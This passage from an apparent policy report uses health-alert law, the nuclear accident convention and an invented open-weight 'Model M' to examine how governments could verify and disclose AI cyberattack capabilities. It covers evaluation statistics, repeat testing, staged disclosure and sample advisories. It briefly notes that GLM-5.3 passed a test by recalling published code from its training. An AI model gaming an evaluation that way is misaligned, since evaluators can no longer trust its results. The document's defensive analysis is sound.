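If a negative result conflicts with other good evidence, a second laboratory should test again with a different method. This rule would have helped in Bunia, where the other evidence was a cluster of deaths among health workers, and it could help with AI. For an AI model, the other evidence might be a university's finding, or the fact that a closed model with similar scores already has the ability being tested for.

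### What ten runs can show

In the invented Model M case, the developer saw no successes in ten runs. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26% (the one-sided 95% upper bound).

More runs bring the bound down, but slowly.

| Runs without a success | Highest compatible success rate (one-sided 95% bound) |
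|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even a low success rate can be dangerous, because an attacker can try many targets. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 similar hospitals has about a 92% chance of breaking into at least one. Real attempts might not be independent, since the first hospital to notice an attack could warn the others.

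The university's three successes in ten runs are just as imprecise, with a two-sided 95% interval of 7% to 65% for the true success rate. The two results could come from equally capable models. If both models had a true success rate of 15%, the developer would have a 20% chance of seeing no successes, and the university an 18% chance of seeing three or more.

The results are therefore weak evidence that the fine-tuned version is better than the original, because chance alone would produce such a split about one time in ten. If each team had done 20 runs, and the university had seen six successes and the other team none, the probability would be about one in a hundred.

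The university has much stronger evidence that its version can complete the attack at all, because a single genuine success would establish that. The same is true of the British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. But the agencies concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks under certain conditions, and one success is reasonable support for that. If another government repeated the test and saw ten failures, that would not refute the agencies' conclusion.

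Successful runs also need checking, as the withdrawn case in Kinshasa did. Testers should read the record of each one to see whether the model really broke into the network. It might instead have exploited a mistake in the simulation or recalled a published solution, as GLM-5.3 did with code from its training.

### What a repeat test must fix

A second laboratory should begin by repeating the university's test as exactly as it can. For the invented Model M, the two laboratories would need to agree on six things:

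- They must use exactly the same weights. Developers sometimes replace a file under the same name, and other people upload compressed copies that may behave differently. The laboratories can compare hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if anything in the file changes.
- The second laboratory needs the university's fine-tuned weights, or at least its training data and settings. If it trains its own version and sees no successes, it cannot easily tell whether the university was wrong or its own training was worse.
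- The prompts, tools, token limits and amount of human help must be the same.
- Both must use the same simulated network, with the same defenders if there are any, and count the same outcome as a success.
- Each must fix the number of runs in advance. A team that stops as soon as it has seen enough successes will tend to overstate the success rate.
- They must give an existing open model the same fine-tuning, tools and number of runs, so that officials can see what Model M adds.

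Suppose the laboratory does 30 runs each with the original Model M, the fine-tuned version, and an older open model fine-tuned the same way. Some results would point to quite different dangers from others.

| Original Model M | Fine-tuned Model M | Fine-tuned older model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Model M had the ability at release, and the developer missed it by chance or through weak elicitation |
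| 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Fine-tuning gives Model M an ability that the older model lacks, or brings it out |
| 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 9 of 30 | The training method is the main danger, and it works on more than one model |
| 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | The laboratory has not reproduced the university's result |

The result in the last row would cast serious doubt on the university's finding. If the fine-tuned version succeeded 30% of the time, 30 failures in a row would happen only about twice in 100,000 tries. The laboratories would then have to look for a difference in their set-ups, or for an error in the university's original runs. The result would not rule out every danger, because a true success rate of 5% would still produce 30 failures in a row about 21% of the time.

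If the laboratory does reproduce the result, it should next try a different simulated hospital network, in case the first simulation was flawed.

### Testing without the developer's consent

In 2026 the WHO depended on Congo's cooperation because the patients and samples were in Congo. The developer of a closed AI model has similar control over a test, since it can refuse access, limit the number of requests or change the model halfway through. Once a developer has published a model's weights, any laboratory with suitable computers can download and test it. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, for example, a third government could have repeated the British and American test without asking Moonshot or China.

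An AI agreement could therefore copy the 24-hour deadline in Article 10 without copying its weakest part, in which a government checks a report about itself. The developer of the invented Model M has records of its original test, including the prompts and token limits, that would help explain why it saw no successes. An international body could ask country A to obtain these records and require it to acknowledge the request within a day. Meanwhile, a laboratory elsewhere could start its own test, so that a refusal would slow the work but not stop it.

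The university's cooperation matters more than the developer's, because only the university has the fine-tuned weights. These weights are a partly finished tool for attacking hospitals, so the university should not send them to everyone who asks. A sensible arrangement would be to give them to two or three government laboratories with secure computers. Governments without such laboratories would have to rely on those laboratories' results, and would probably find a warning more convincing if laboratories in rival countries had reached the same answer.

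### Would the invented Model M be an emergency?

The PHEIC definition would need some changes to work for AI. Requiring a risk to other countries excludes many disease outbreaks, because they never leave the country where they begin, but it would exclude very few models with public weights, because the files are already abroad. Requiring the need for a coordinated response would exclude more, but a model that is good at attacking hospitals could easily meet that condition, because hospitals in many countries use similar software. The decision would therefore depend mostly on whether the event was "extraordinary", which officials could judge only by comparing Model M with older open models.

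Declaring an emergency on the university's evidence alone would be premature. Officials should first order a repeat test, which might take days rather than months. Tedros declared the Ebola emergency before he knew the size of the outbreak, but after a laboratory had identified the virus. For Model M, the nearest equivalent to that identification would be a successful repeat by a second laboratory, together with evidence that the older model cannot do the same.

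Somebody would also have to decide whether the report is an emergency. Giving that decision to one official, as Article 12 does, lets it be made quickly, and the events of 2026 suggest that experts can review a declaration afterwards without much loss. The official would have to consult country A, which might want to protect its developer, country B, which hosts the weights, and country C, where the university found the danger. A 48-hour limit on those consultations would be worth copying, because people can keep downloading the model while the governments talk.

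## Who is told, in what order, and what does the alert say?

Health officials usually warn people in stages, often telling other governments first and in confidence, then health departments and hospitals, and finally the public. Publishing a warning about a virus rarely makes the virus more dangerous, but attackers could use a public warning about an AI model that anyone can download to choose which model to use. The order and wording of warnings therefore matter more for AI.

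### What each type of message asks of the reader

The CDC now defines three types of message on its Health Alert Network (HAN). A Health Alert covers the most important incidents, a Health Advisory gives important information about an incident, and a Health Update adds to what readers already know. Older definitions, in the Center for Preparedness and Response's *HAN Message Types*, also included how quickly readers should act. The Utah health department's *Health Alert Network* sets a deadline for forwarding each type.

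| Type | What the CDC used to tell readers | Forward in Utah within |
|---|---|---|
| Health Alert | Act or pay attention immediately | 1 hour |
| Health Advisory | Follow the recommendations, though perhaps not immediately | 24 hours |
| Health Update | Immediate action is unlikely to be necessary | 3 business days |
| Info Service | This is general information, and immediate action is unlikely to be necessary | No longer listed |

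The Info Service seems to be obsolete. The CDC no longer defines it, although one sentence of its overview still mentions "Info Services" among the messages it sends.

An AI warning system should copy Utah's deadlines. A hospital manager who receives "important information" at midnight cannot tell whether to wake anyone, but the instruction to "forward within one hour" makes it clear that they should if necessary.

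### From the CDC to a doctor

Few doctors need to hear from the CDC directly, because alerts can reach them through other organizations. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Health Alert Network* (2016) describes a three-step relay. The CDC or the state sends a message to local and tribal health departments, which send it to hospitals and clinics, which pass it to their doctors and nurses. Each level can add local information.

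Minnesota asks recipients to forward alerts within an hour and advisories within 24 hours. If the local department and the hospital both take the full time, a doctor receives an alert two hours after the local department does, and an advisory two days after. A message can also fail to reach doctors if any organisation doesn't forward it, so Minnesota tells each one to plan for messages that arrive at night or while the usual contact is on holiday.

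Actual delays vary. The CDC issued advisory 498, about respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), on the afternoon of 5 September 2023. New York City's copy, the Department of Health and Mental Hygiene's *2023 Health Advisory #20* (2023), is dated three days later. The delay probably did little harm. The city pointed out in its cover note that New York State had already sent related alerts, and the virus was increasing in the Southeast, from which it usually takes two to three months to spread north and west.

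South Dakota was faster with the CDC's advisory on the 2026 Ebola outbreak. Its Department of Health issued *CDC HAN Health Advisory 530* (2026) the same day as the CDC's original, adding the state's own telephone number and a reminder to doctors to report any suspected case immediately. Doctors in South Dakota could use both additions, which the CDC could not easily have included for all fifty states.

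### Inside the RSV message

The CDC's RSV advisory begins by summarizing where the virus was increasing, who was most at risk and what doctors should do, so a reader who stopped there would know the main points.

The background section contains the evidence. In Florida, the share of positive RSV tests had been above 3% since late July. In Georgia, RSV hospitalizations among young children had risen from 2 to 7 per 100,000 in two weeks. The national figure was still below the level that marks the start of the season, and the CDC cautioned that data for the latest two weeks might be incomplete.

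The alert then lists separate recommendations for each audience. The CDC advised doctors to offer babies nirsevimab, a new protective antibody, once it arrived, which the agency expected by early October. It also advised them to discuss vaccination with patients aged 60 or over. It told the public whom to ask about these products and when to stay at home. The alert ends with links and scientific references but has no telephone number for urgent questions.

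Ebola required a more detailed message. CDC (2026) wrote separate recommendations for clinicians, health departments, laboratories, travellers and the public. Doctors who suspected a case were to call their local or state health department, which could reach a CDC specialist at any hour, so questions followed the same route as the alert in reverse. To guard against false negatives like those in Bunia, the CDC advised hospitals to keep patients isolated and test them again if they had tested negative on a sample taken less than 72 hours after symptoms began.

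The Ebola advisory also shows how quickly an alert can become outdated. It came out on 19 May with case numbers from 16 May and described one patient in Uganda, although Uganda had confirmed a second. The text put the CDC's travel notice for Congo at Level 3, while a link at the bottom labelled it Level 2. Neither advisory set a time for the next update, so readers could not know whether the lack of an update meant nothing had changed.

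An alert about AI could use the same structure, but it should also give the time of the next update and link to a single page with the current version. Otherwise, hundreds of inboxes will contain conflicting versions.

### Do health workers remember the messages?

Health agencies had sent such messages for years when *Public Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Communications with Health Care Providers* (Revere, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the research and found that little was known about how effective the messages were.

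The REACH trial, run in Washington State and Montana between 2009 and 2012, compared methods of delivering public health messages (Baseman, Revere and colleagues, 2016, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of the Effectiveness of Traditional and Mobile Public Health Communications*). Researchers randomly assigned 848 doctors, pharmacists, vets and other health workers to receive messages by email, fax or text, or to receive none. The messages concerned real but less urgent matters, such as salmonella and opioid prescribing. Interviewers telephoned five to ten days after each message and asked what it had been about.

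| Method | Recalled the topic | Recalled the topic, leaving out known delivery failures |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 45% | 48% |
| Fax | 38% | 48% |
| Text message | 37% | 39% |
| No message | 3% | not applicable |

All three methods worked much better than sending nothing, but more than half of the answers were wrong even when the message had apparently arrived. Fax did worse than email mainly because more faxes failed to arrive, so an agency might gain more from correcting its contact list than from rewriting its messages.

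The result for text messages is harder to interpret. The researchers excluded 407 of the 651 interviews in that group for delivery failures. The published counts imply that people recalled the topic in 36% of the excluded interviews, compared with 3% in the control group. Either many of the supposedly undelivered messages had arrived, or the counts contain an error.

People who opened the link in a message had 3.9 times the odds of recalling its topic. This is weak evidence that links help memory, because people who already care about a topic are more likely to open the link.

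### Too many alerts, or too few

Frequent messages may make each one easier to forget. *Public health communications and alert fatigue* (Baseman, Revere and colleagues, 2013) studied 528 of the trial's participants, all in King County, which includes Seattle. Each additional message per week from the local health department was associated with 41% lower odds of recalling a trial message. That would lower a 50% chance of recall to about 37%, with a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 47%, so the effect could be large or quite small.

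The researchers randomised how people received the trial's messages, but not how many other messages they received. That number depended largely on who had joined the health department's mailing lists, and people who join may differ from people who don't. A message's topic probably affects recall too. Two trial messages went out when subscribers were receiving about one other message every three weeks. Among people who remembered receiving something, 75% recalled the topic of one message and 63% the topic of the other.

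Sending very few alerts has its own risks. Connecticut Public's *A drop in CDC health alerts leaves doctors 'flying blind'* (2026) reports that the CDC issued only six HAN messages in 2025. The number varies from year to year but is usually much higher. As of February 2026, the CDC had sent no HAN message about measles since the previous March, even though South Carolina was having one of the worst American outbreaks in decades. Critics blamed political control and mass firings at the CDC. A spokesman for its parent department called claims that the agency had pulled back "false".

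The pace stayed slow in 2026. If the CDC numbers its messages consecutively, it sent only two in the twelve weeks after the Ebola advisory. One of them, *Risk of Severe Arboviral Disease in Patients Receiving B Cell-Depleting or Modulating Medications* (2026), was about patients whose medicines leave them vulnerable to viruses spread by mosquitoes and ticks. Doctors may remember alerts more easily when they get fewer of them, but that doesn't help if an alert they need, such as one about measles, is never sent.

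AI capability warnings alone would probably not overwhelm hospitals. In the earlier example, an independent repeat test cut 13 alarms a year to about four, or one every three months. But these warnings would add to the many security notices hospital technicians already receive, so each one should tell technicians to do something the other notices do not, or to act sooner.

### Channels closed to the public

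Governments can share information they are less sure of if they limit who reads it. The WHO runs a secure website, the Event Information Site, for National IHR Focal Points, and publishes Disease Outbreak News for anyone to read. On 5 January 2020 it used both to report the unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan that turned out to be covid-19.

The EU's Early Warning and Response System connects national health authorities with one another and with the European Commission. Countries post an alert when a serious threat could affect more than one member state, may need a coordinated response, and is unusual, fast-growing or likely to cause significant illness or death. A country that notifies the WHO of a possible international emergency must alert its EU partners first or at the same time.

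In the United States, the CDC created Epi-X, the Epidemic Information Exchange, for approved health officials. An official who sees a few strange cases can describe them there and ask whether others have seen anything similar, without alarming the public over what may be a coincidence.

A state can also restrict its part of the HAN. North Carolina Public Health requires a login for its *Health Alert Network* and tells users not to share alerts with unauthorised people. South Dakota and New York City, by contrast, post copies of CDC advisories on public websites.

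### When the WHO may share what a country told it

Article 11 of the IHR requires the WHO to send other governments, in confidence and as soon as possible, the information they need to respond to a health risk. The article also protects countries that report. Unless the country agrees, the WHO may not make its notification, its consultation or its report of a danger abroad generally available to other governments until at least one of these conditions holds:

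- The WHO's Director-General has declared an international emergency.
- The WHO has confirmed evidence of international spread.
- Evidence suggests that control measures are unlikely to stop the spread, because of the nature of the disease or contamination or the way it travels.
- Evidence suggests that the country lacks the capacity to prevent further spread.
- So many travellers or goods may be affected that countries need international controls immediately.

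The WHO must consult the country where the event is happening before it shares the information. After sharing protected information with governments, it may release that information to the public only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative, independent account. A government can therefore report early without expecting its report to be made public right away.

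Copying these rules literally would give almost no protection to a report about the hypothetical Model M. The weights had crossed borders before the university tested them, and nobody can recall the copies, so at least two of the conditions would be met from the start.

Secrecy under the IHR mostly spares the reporting country from premature restrictions on travel and trade, whereas for Model M it would mainly deny attackers useful information while hospitals prepared. An AI agreement should therefore link publication to the state of the defences. Officials could publish when hospitals had had a fixed time to act, when an attack occurred or when the finding leaked. Article 11's condition for publication fits a leak well, because an official account may help defenders more than attackers once rumours about a model are circulating.

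### A warning that attackers can read

Software researchers already have a procedure for handling dangerous information, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the details become public later. A coordinator can help when the flaw affects several companies.

A deadline prevents the maker from delaying forever. Google's security team Project Zero normally allows 90 days for a fix, then gives users another 30 days to install it before publishing the details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has seven days. In July 2025 the team also began publicly naming the affected product about a week after reporting a flaw, while keeping the technical details private.

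The developer of an open model cannot repair downloaded copies, but the weaknesses in the systems it attacks may still be fixable. If the invented Model M succeeds by using an unknown flaw in hospital software, the software's maker can repair the flaw before anyone publishes a warning. But no single company can fix weak passwords, so if the model succeeds by guessing them, thousands of hospitals have to act.

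Even a fix can help attackers because it reveals where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Officials should therefore count the time hospitals need to install an update as well as the time the software maker needs to release it.

A restricted warning becomes harder to keep secret as more people receive it. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%, but with 500 it is over 99%. Somebody else may also discover the same ability. If the chance of that is 10% each week, the cumulative chance is 19% after two weeks and 72% after twelve. The 1% and 10% figures are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, secrecy is probably best used to gain days or weeks for the most urgent repairs, with publication planned from the beginning.

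Officials can also send each recipient only what it needs. One possible order for the invented Model M is:

| When | Recipient | What it needs | What officials can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repeat test | Two or three government laboratories | The fine-tuned weights and full test records | Nothing relevant to the test |
| As soon as testers identify a flaw | The maker of the affected software | Technical details of the flaw | The model's name and how the university trained it |
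| When the repeat test succeeds | National cybersecurity agencies, the developer and the hosting platform | The finding, the confidence in it and the affected versions | The training method and the steps of the attack |
| Within a day of that | Hospital security staff | The general weaknesses to repair, and by when | The training method and the steps of the attack |
| Two weeks later, or earlier after a leak or an attack | The public | A short description of the danger and what to do | Anything that would help someone repeat the result |

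The hospitals that most need a warning may be the hardest to reach privately. Only 24% of the health workers in the King County study belonged to any of the health department's mailing lists. A small hospital with one part-time technician may not have joined a security network either, so a public alert could be the only warning it receives. This is a strong reason to publish the alert eventually, even though attackers will read it too.

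### The clearinghouse proposed in 2024

Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, a June 2024 proposal by a group of researchers, adapts vulnerability disclosure to AI. It defines a dual-use capability as one that poses a serious risk to security or public safety, though it may also help defenders. The researchers had interviewed 66 experts, many of whom complained that existing definitions were too vague.

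Under the proposal, finders report the capabilities they discover to a coordinator, preferably an office inside the US government. Finders may be developers, contractors, independent researchers or government testers. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the important ones to defenders, who include government agencies, AI companies, and others who can reduce the particular risk, such as companies that make DNA to order.

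The researchers expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year and estimated an initial annual budget of about $8 million, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. They wanted one office to receive reports because a finder often doesn't know whom to tell, as the university doesn't in the invented Model M case. Groups of specialist agencies would handle the response, since an office with expertise in hacking may have little in biology.

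The researchers wrote that success requires attackers to be still unaware of the capability or unable to get a model that has it. Publishing the weights removes the second protection, or weakens it if the capability appears only after difficult fine-tuning. For Model M, the plan would depend mostly on keeping the finding secret, which cannot be done indefinitely.

The researchers hoped to strengthen a reporting system that President Biden had created by executive order in 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. They also wanted more money for the US government's AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI, one of the agencies that tested Kimi K3.

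Other parts of the idea have appeared separately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. California has a confidential portal, but only for reporting incidents. The United States still appears to have no office that must accept capability reports from anyone and pass them to defenders.

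Even the full proposal would leave an international gap because it centred on the United States, which could choose whether to pass a warning to close allies or other affected governments. Hospitals in other countries would depend on that choice. A channel like the Event Information Site would reach every participating government at the same time, but some of them might use the information for their own attacks. That risk is another reason to leave the training method out of even the restricted alert.

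### Two alerts about the invented Model M

Suppose a government laboratory repeats the university's test. The fine-tuned version of the invented Model M succeeds in 9 of 30 runs, while the original Model M and a fine-tuned older model fail every time. No hospital has reported an attack. Officials might then send the following restricted advisory, in which the actions are only examples.

> **INVENTED EXAMPLE: RESTRICTED ADVISORY**
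>
> **Issued:** Monday, 14:00 UTC
>
> **For:** National cybersecurity agencies and named hospital security contacts. Forward within 24 hours, and only to people who need this information to protect a hospital.
>
> **Finding:** A modified version of Model M can complete a simulated attack on a hospital network. A university found this, and a government laboratory repeated the result, with 9 successes in 30 runs. We know of no attack on a real hospital.
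>
> **Confidence:** We have high confidence that the modified version can complete the simulation, but low confidence that it would succeed against a real hospital, because the simulation had no active defenders.
>
> **Affected versions:** One modified version is affected, and it is not public. Other people may be able to produce a similar one. The original succeeded in 0 of 30 runs, which does not prove that it is safe.
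>
> **Actions:** Install overdue security updates, check remote-access accounts and test offline backups by Friday. Report suspicious activity immediately.
>
> **Contact:** Your national agency's 24-hour duty officer.
>
> **Next update:** Thursday, 14:00 UTC, even if nothing has changed.

Two weeks later, officials could publish a shorter version.

> **INVENTED EXAMPLE: PUBLIC ADVISORY**
>
> **Issued:** Monday, 14:00 UTC
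>
> **For:** Hospitals, their software suppliers and the public
>
> **Finding:** Model M, an AI model that anyone can download, may help attackers break into hospital networks. We know of no attack on a real hospital.
>
> **Confidence:** We have high confidence that the danger exists in a simulation, but low confidence that an attack would succeed against a well-defended hospital.
>
> **Affected versions:** We have not ruled out any version.
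>
> **Actions:** Hospitals should install overdue security updates, check remote-access accounts and test offline backups this week. Patients should keep their appointments.
>
> **Contact:** Hospitals should call their national cybersecurity agency, which is open 24 hours a day.
>
> **Next update:** Friday, 14:00 UTC, even if nothing has changed

Both advisories separate confidence in the test from confidence that its result applies to real hospitals. Given only one rating, a hospital could respond to "high" by disconnecting its systems, or to "low" by ignoring a result that a second laboratory had confirmed.

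The public advisory omits the success rates and the fact that further training made the difference. Its line about affected versions is still accurate, because 30 failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%. Naming Model M has a drawback, but the hosting platform and the model's ordinary users need the name. The name would probably have leaked anyway after two weeks in hundreds of inboxes.

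## What do states owe one another, and what happens when they stay silent?

Under the IHR, a government must report a possible international emergency and answer the WHO's questions about it, but nobody can punish a government that does neither. No treaty clearly requires a government to warn others about a dangerous AI model. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by late November there was no public sign that it was working.

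### Duties without penalties

The IHR are binding law, under which countries "shall" notify the WHO and answer its requests for verification. But a country may turn down the WHO's help, and the recommendations that follow a PHEIC are by definition "non-binding advice".

The IHR set no fine or other sanction for a country that breaks a binding duty. If another country complains, the two must first try to negotiate. They can then agree to take the dispute to the Director-General, who can try to resolve it but cannot impose a settlement. Arbitration is compulsory only if both countries have accepted it in advance.

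In negotiations over the 2024 IHR amendments, the United States and the European Union wanted a body that would scrutinize compliance more closely. African countries successfully proposed a more political committee instead. It includes every country bound by the IHR and must meet at least once every two years and work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, write that the negotiations nearly collapsed and that compliance was one of the main disputes, so governments might have lost the other amendments if they had insisted on a tougher committee.

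The committee may help a country that reports late because it has too few laboratories, but it can do little about a government that hides an outbreak on purpose. Such a government has less reason to fear the committee than to fear that a doctor, a newspaper or a neighbouring country will reveal the outbreak first.

### The right to refuse new rules

An ordinary treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, but amendments to the IHR bind every party that does not object in time. Parties had ten months, until 19 July 2025, to object to the 2024 amendments.

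Eleven countries objected to the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of them said they would withdraw their objections once their parliaments had approved the changes. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have had political reasons, mostly a fear that the amendments would interfere with their sovereignty.

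The United States objected even though it had started the reform, with a broad package of proposals in January 2022. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order that began the American withdrawal from the WHO. Mexico Business News' *World Health Organization Responds to US Withdrawal Notification* reports that the order also declared that steps taken to advance the amendments would not bind the United States. The IHR require a country to send its rejection to the Director-General, so that declaration wasn't enough. The government announced its formal rejection on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline.

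On 22 January 2026 the United States announced that it had completed its withdrawal from the WHO. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) says the country left because the organization had mishandled covid-19, failed to reform and lacked independence from member states. WHO (2026) instead called the decision a "notification of withdrawal" and said that it raised issues for its Executive Board.

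It is unclear whether the United States still has a legal duty to report an outbreak. A country can follow the IHR without belonging to the WHO, because Article 64 lets non-members join the regulations and withdraw with six months' notice. But that article concerns countries that joined as non-members, and the IHR contain no explicit rule for a member that leaves the WHO. The United States may remain bound by the older text of the IHR until it formally withdraws from that too, or its obligations may have come with WHO membership and ended with it. Phelan and Gostin also treat membership and status under the IHR as separate questions.

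An AI agreement with the same opt-out could take effect quickly and attract many countries. But it would be much less useful if the United States or China opted out, since most of the leading developers are in those two countries.

### What China told the WHO in January 2020

On 30 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan sent local hospitals an urgent internal notice about pneumonia of unknown cause. The notice soon leaked online, and on 31 December the commission published a statement describing 27 cases. WHO staff in China found the statement on the commission's website, and EIOS picked up a ProMED post about the same cluster. The WHO therefore first learned of covid-19 from public sources rather than from a notification.

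On 1 January 2020, the WHO asked China to verify the reports, and it repeated the request on 2 January. China replied on 3 January that it knew of 44 cases. This was about a day after the 24-hour limit, unless Chinese officials had acknowledged the first request in a message missing from the WHO's published timeline.

The short delay in China's reply mattered less than what the world was not told. On the day China replied, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had privately warned his colleagues. A laboratory in Shanghai had sequenced the virus by 5 January, but its researchers did not publish the genome until 11 January. The next day, the authorities ordered the laboratory to close for "rectification". Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January, but Chinese officials did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was passing from person to person.

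The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree whether there was an emergency. Tedros declared a PHEIC on 30 January, after the committee met again. IPP Media's *WHO regrets US message of withdrawal, emphasizes commitment to global health* quotes the WHO's reply to American criticism, in which the WHO points out that fewer than 100 cases and no deaths had been reported outside China when Tedros made the declaration.

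The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its member states' request, still thought the declaration was late. In its final report, published in May 2021, the panel concluded that the Director-General could have declared a PHEIC on 22 January 2020, eight days before he did. It also found that local and national authorities in China could have applied public health measures more forcefully that month.

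The panel blamed other governments as well as China and the WHO. Many governments did little even after the declaration, and the panel called February 2020 a lost month. A faster declaration would have helped only if governments had acted on it, and their behaviour in February gives little reason to think most would have.

The panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about a dangerous outbreak without a government's approval, and to send investigators at short notice. The 2024 amendments gave the WHO neither power. It must still consult the affected country before it shares information, and it can only offer to help with an investigation.

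A deadline does little to stop a government from answering on time but leaving out the important part. Outsiders can easily see whether a reply arrived within 24 hours, but they may not learn for months what officials knew when they sent it. Even if other governments could test an AI model themselves, they would depend on the developer's government to reveal any dangerous results the company saw before release.

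### Southern Africa reports Omicron

In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa found a heavily mutated variant of the virus that causes covid-19. South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November, and its scientists announced the discovery the next day. The WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November.

Other governments immediately restricted travel. The United Kingdom suspended flights from six southern African countries from midday on 26 November, EU countries agreed on similar restrictions the same day, and the United States barred most foreign travellers from eight countries from 29 November. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in sequencing viruses.

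Omicron had already spread abroad when South Africa reported it. Dutch scientists later found the variant in a sample taken in the Netherlands on 19 November, five days before the report. The Netherlands may also have been exporting the variant, but the country escaped the travel bans because nobody had examined the sample yet.

Article 43 of the IHR lets a country go beyond the WHO's recommendations if it bases its decision on scientific principles and the available evidence, including WHO advice, and if no reasonably available alternative would protect people equally well while restricting travel less. A country that refuses entry to travellers or delays them for more than 24 hours must send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours of introducing the measure and review it within three months.

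A ban lasting a few days was defensible by this standard. Nobody knew how severe Omicron was or how well vaccines would work against it, and Article 43 allows a government to act on incomplete information. But the WHO had advised against blanket bans, and testing and quarantine were available alternatives. The case for the bans became much weaker once the variant was spreading elsewhere. The United States confirmed its first case on 1 December, yet kept its restrictions until 31 December. The restrictions also exempted American citizens, who could carry the virus home as easily as anyone else. In January 2022 the WHO's Emergency Committee concluded that travel restrictions had failed to limit Omicron's spread.

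No court or arbitrator has ruled on the bans. A country harmed by such a measure can ask for consultations with the country that imposed it, and since the 2024 amendments the Director-General may help arrange them. That was the only change to Article 43, even though countries had proposed much clearer limits. The change would not have saved South Africa's tourist season, because governments could have kept their bans in place during the consultations.

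South Africa complied with the IHR and faced travel bans within two days, while China faced no penalty under the IHR for the information it withheld. Two years before the bans, some Focal Points had told Packer and colleagues that fear for tourism or trade affected how fast they reported. The bans gave them another reason to hesitate.

### The treaty that followed Chernobyl

Governments have also agreed on rules for reporting nuclear accidents. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told other countries nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had found radioactive material on their shoes and Sweden had asked for an explanation. In September 1986 governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect the next month.

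| | International Health Regulations | Nuclear convention |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | An event that may be an international emergency | An accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and may significantly affect safety in another country |
| Who must report | The country where the event occurs | The country that has jurisdiction or control over the facility, activity or company involved |
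| Who receives the report | The WHO, which may inform others | Countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the IAEA itself |
| Deadline | 24 hours after assessment | "Forthwith" |
| Main exception | None for military or secret causes | Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary |
| Disputes | Negotiation; arbitration only for countries that accept it | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but countries can opt out |

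The convention also requires the country to send any information it has on the time and place of the accident, its likely cause and development, the type and amount of radioactive material, the weather, monitoring results, and the measures taken to protect people. The country must promptly answer further questions from an affected country. It can mark information as confidential but must give others enough to protect themselves.

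A country's duty to report an accident depends on whether it has jurisdiction or control over the activity involved, not on where the accident happens. For example, a country must report a serious accident with its nuclear-powered satellite even if the satellite falls on another country's territory. This suits AI better than the IHR's rule because a government keeps its authority over a developer even when copies of the model are abroad.

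The trigger suits AI less well because it requires an accident, not just a hazard. If an engineer discovers a dangerous flaw in a type of reactor used in ten countries, the convention does not require her government to tell the other nine. A similar trigger for AI would not cover the hypothetical Model M.

Serious accidents are rare, so the convention's record is short. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan kept the IAEA informed, but the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo a week later to ask for faster and more detailed information. Three weeks after the accident, South Korea complained that Japan had not told it before releasing contaminated water into the sea.

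The clearest case of silence came in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium and no country reported an accident. Scientists who compared the measurements with weather data traced the cloud to the southern Urals and suspected Mayak, a Russian plant that processes nuclear fuel. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The amounts that reached other European countries were too small to endanger anyone, so a Russian accident might not have met the convention's threshold for notification. A government that wanted to avoid embarrassment could decide for itself that its accident was too minor to report.

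Both Chernobyl and the ruthenium cloud became known because other countries could measure the radioactivity themselves. Outsiders can check an AI model in a similar way when its weights are published, provided somebody runs the right test.

### Which government should report Model M?

An AI agreement could require the government of country A (the developer's), B (the host's) or C (the university's) to report the hypothetical Model M.

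| Who must report | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's government (A) | It can demand the developer's test records | It may want to protect the company, and could be the last to hear about a finding made abroad |
| The host's government (B) | It can ask the platform for download figures and the names of modified versions | It has no special knowledge of the model, and copies also circulate elsewhere |
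| Whichever government learns first (here probably C) | It can report a danger found anywhere | It can pretend not to know, or avoid testing so that it never finds out |

The nuclear convention's approach would put the duty on A. That works when the developer finds the danger, but A may know nothing about the university's fine-tuned version. B is even less suited to the duty, because its platform may host millions of files, and making B responsible for all of them would probably just encourage developers to upload their models in another country.

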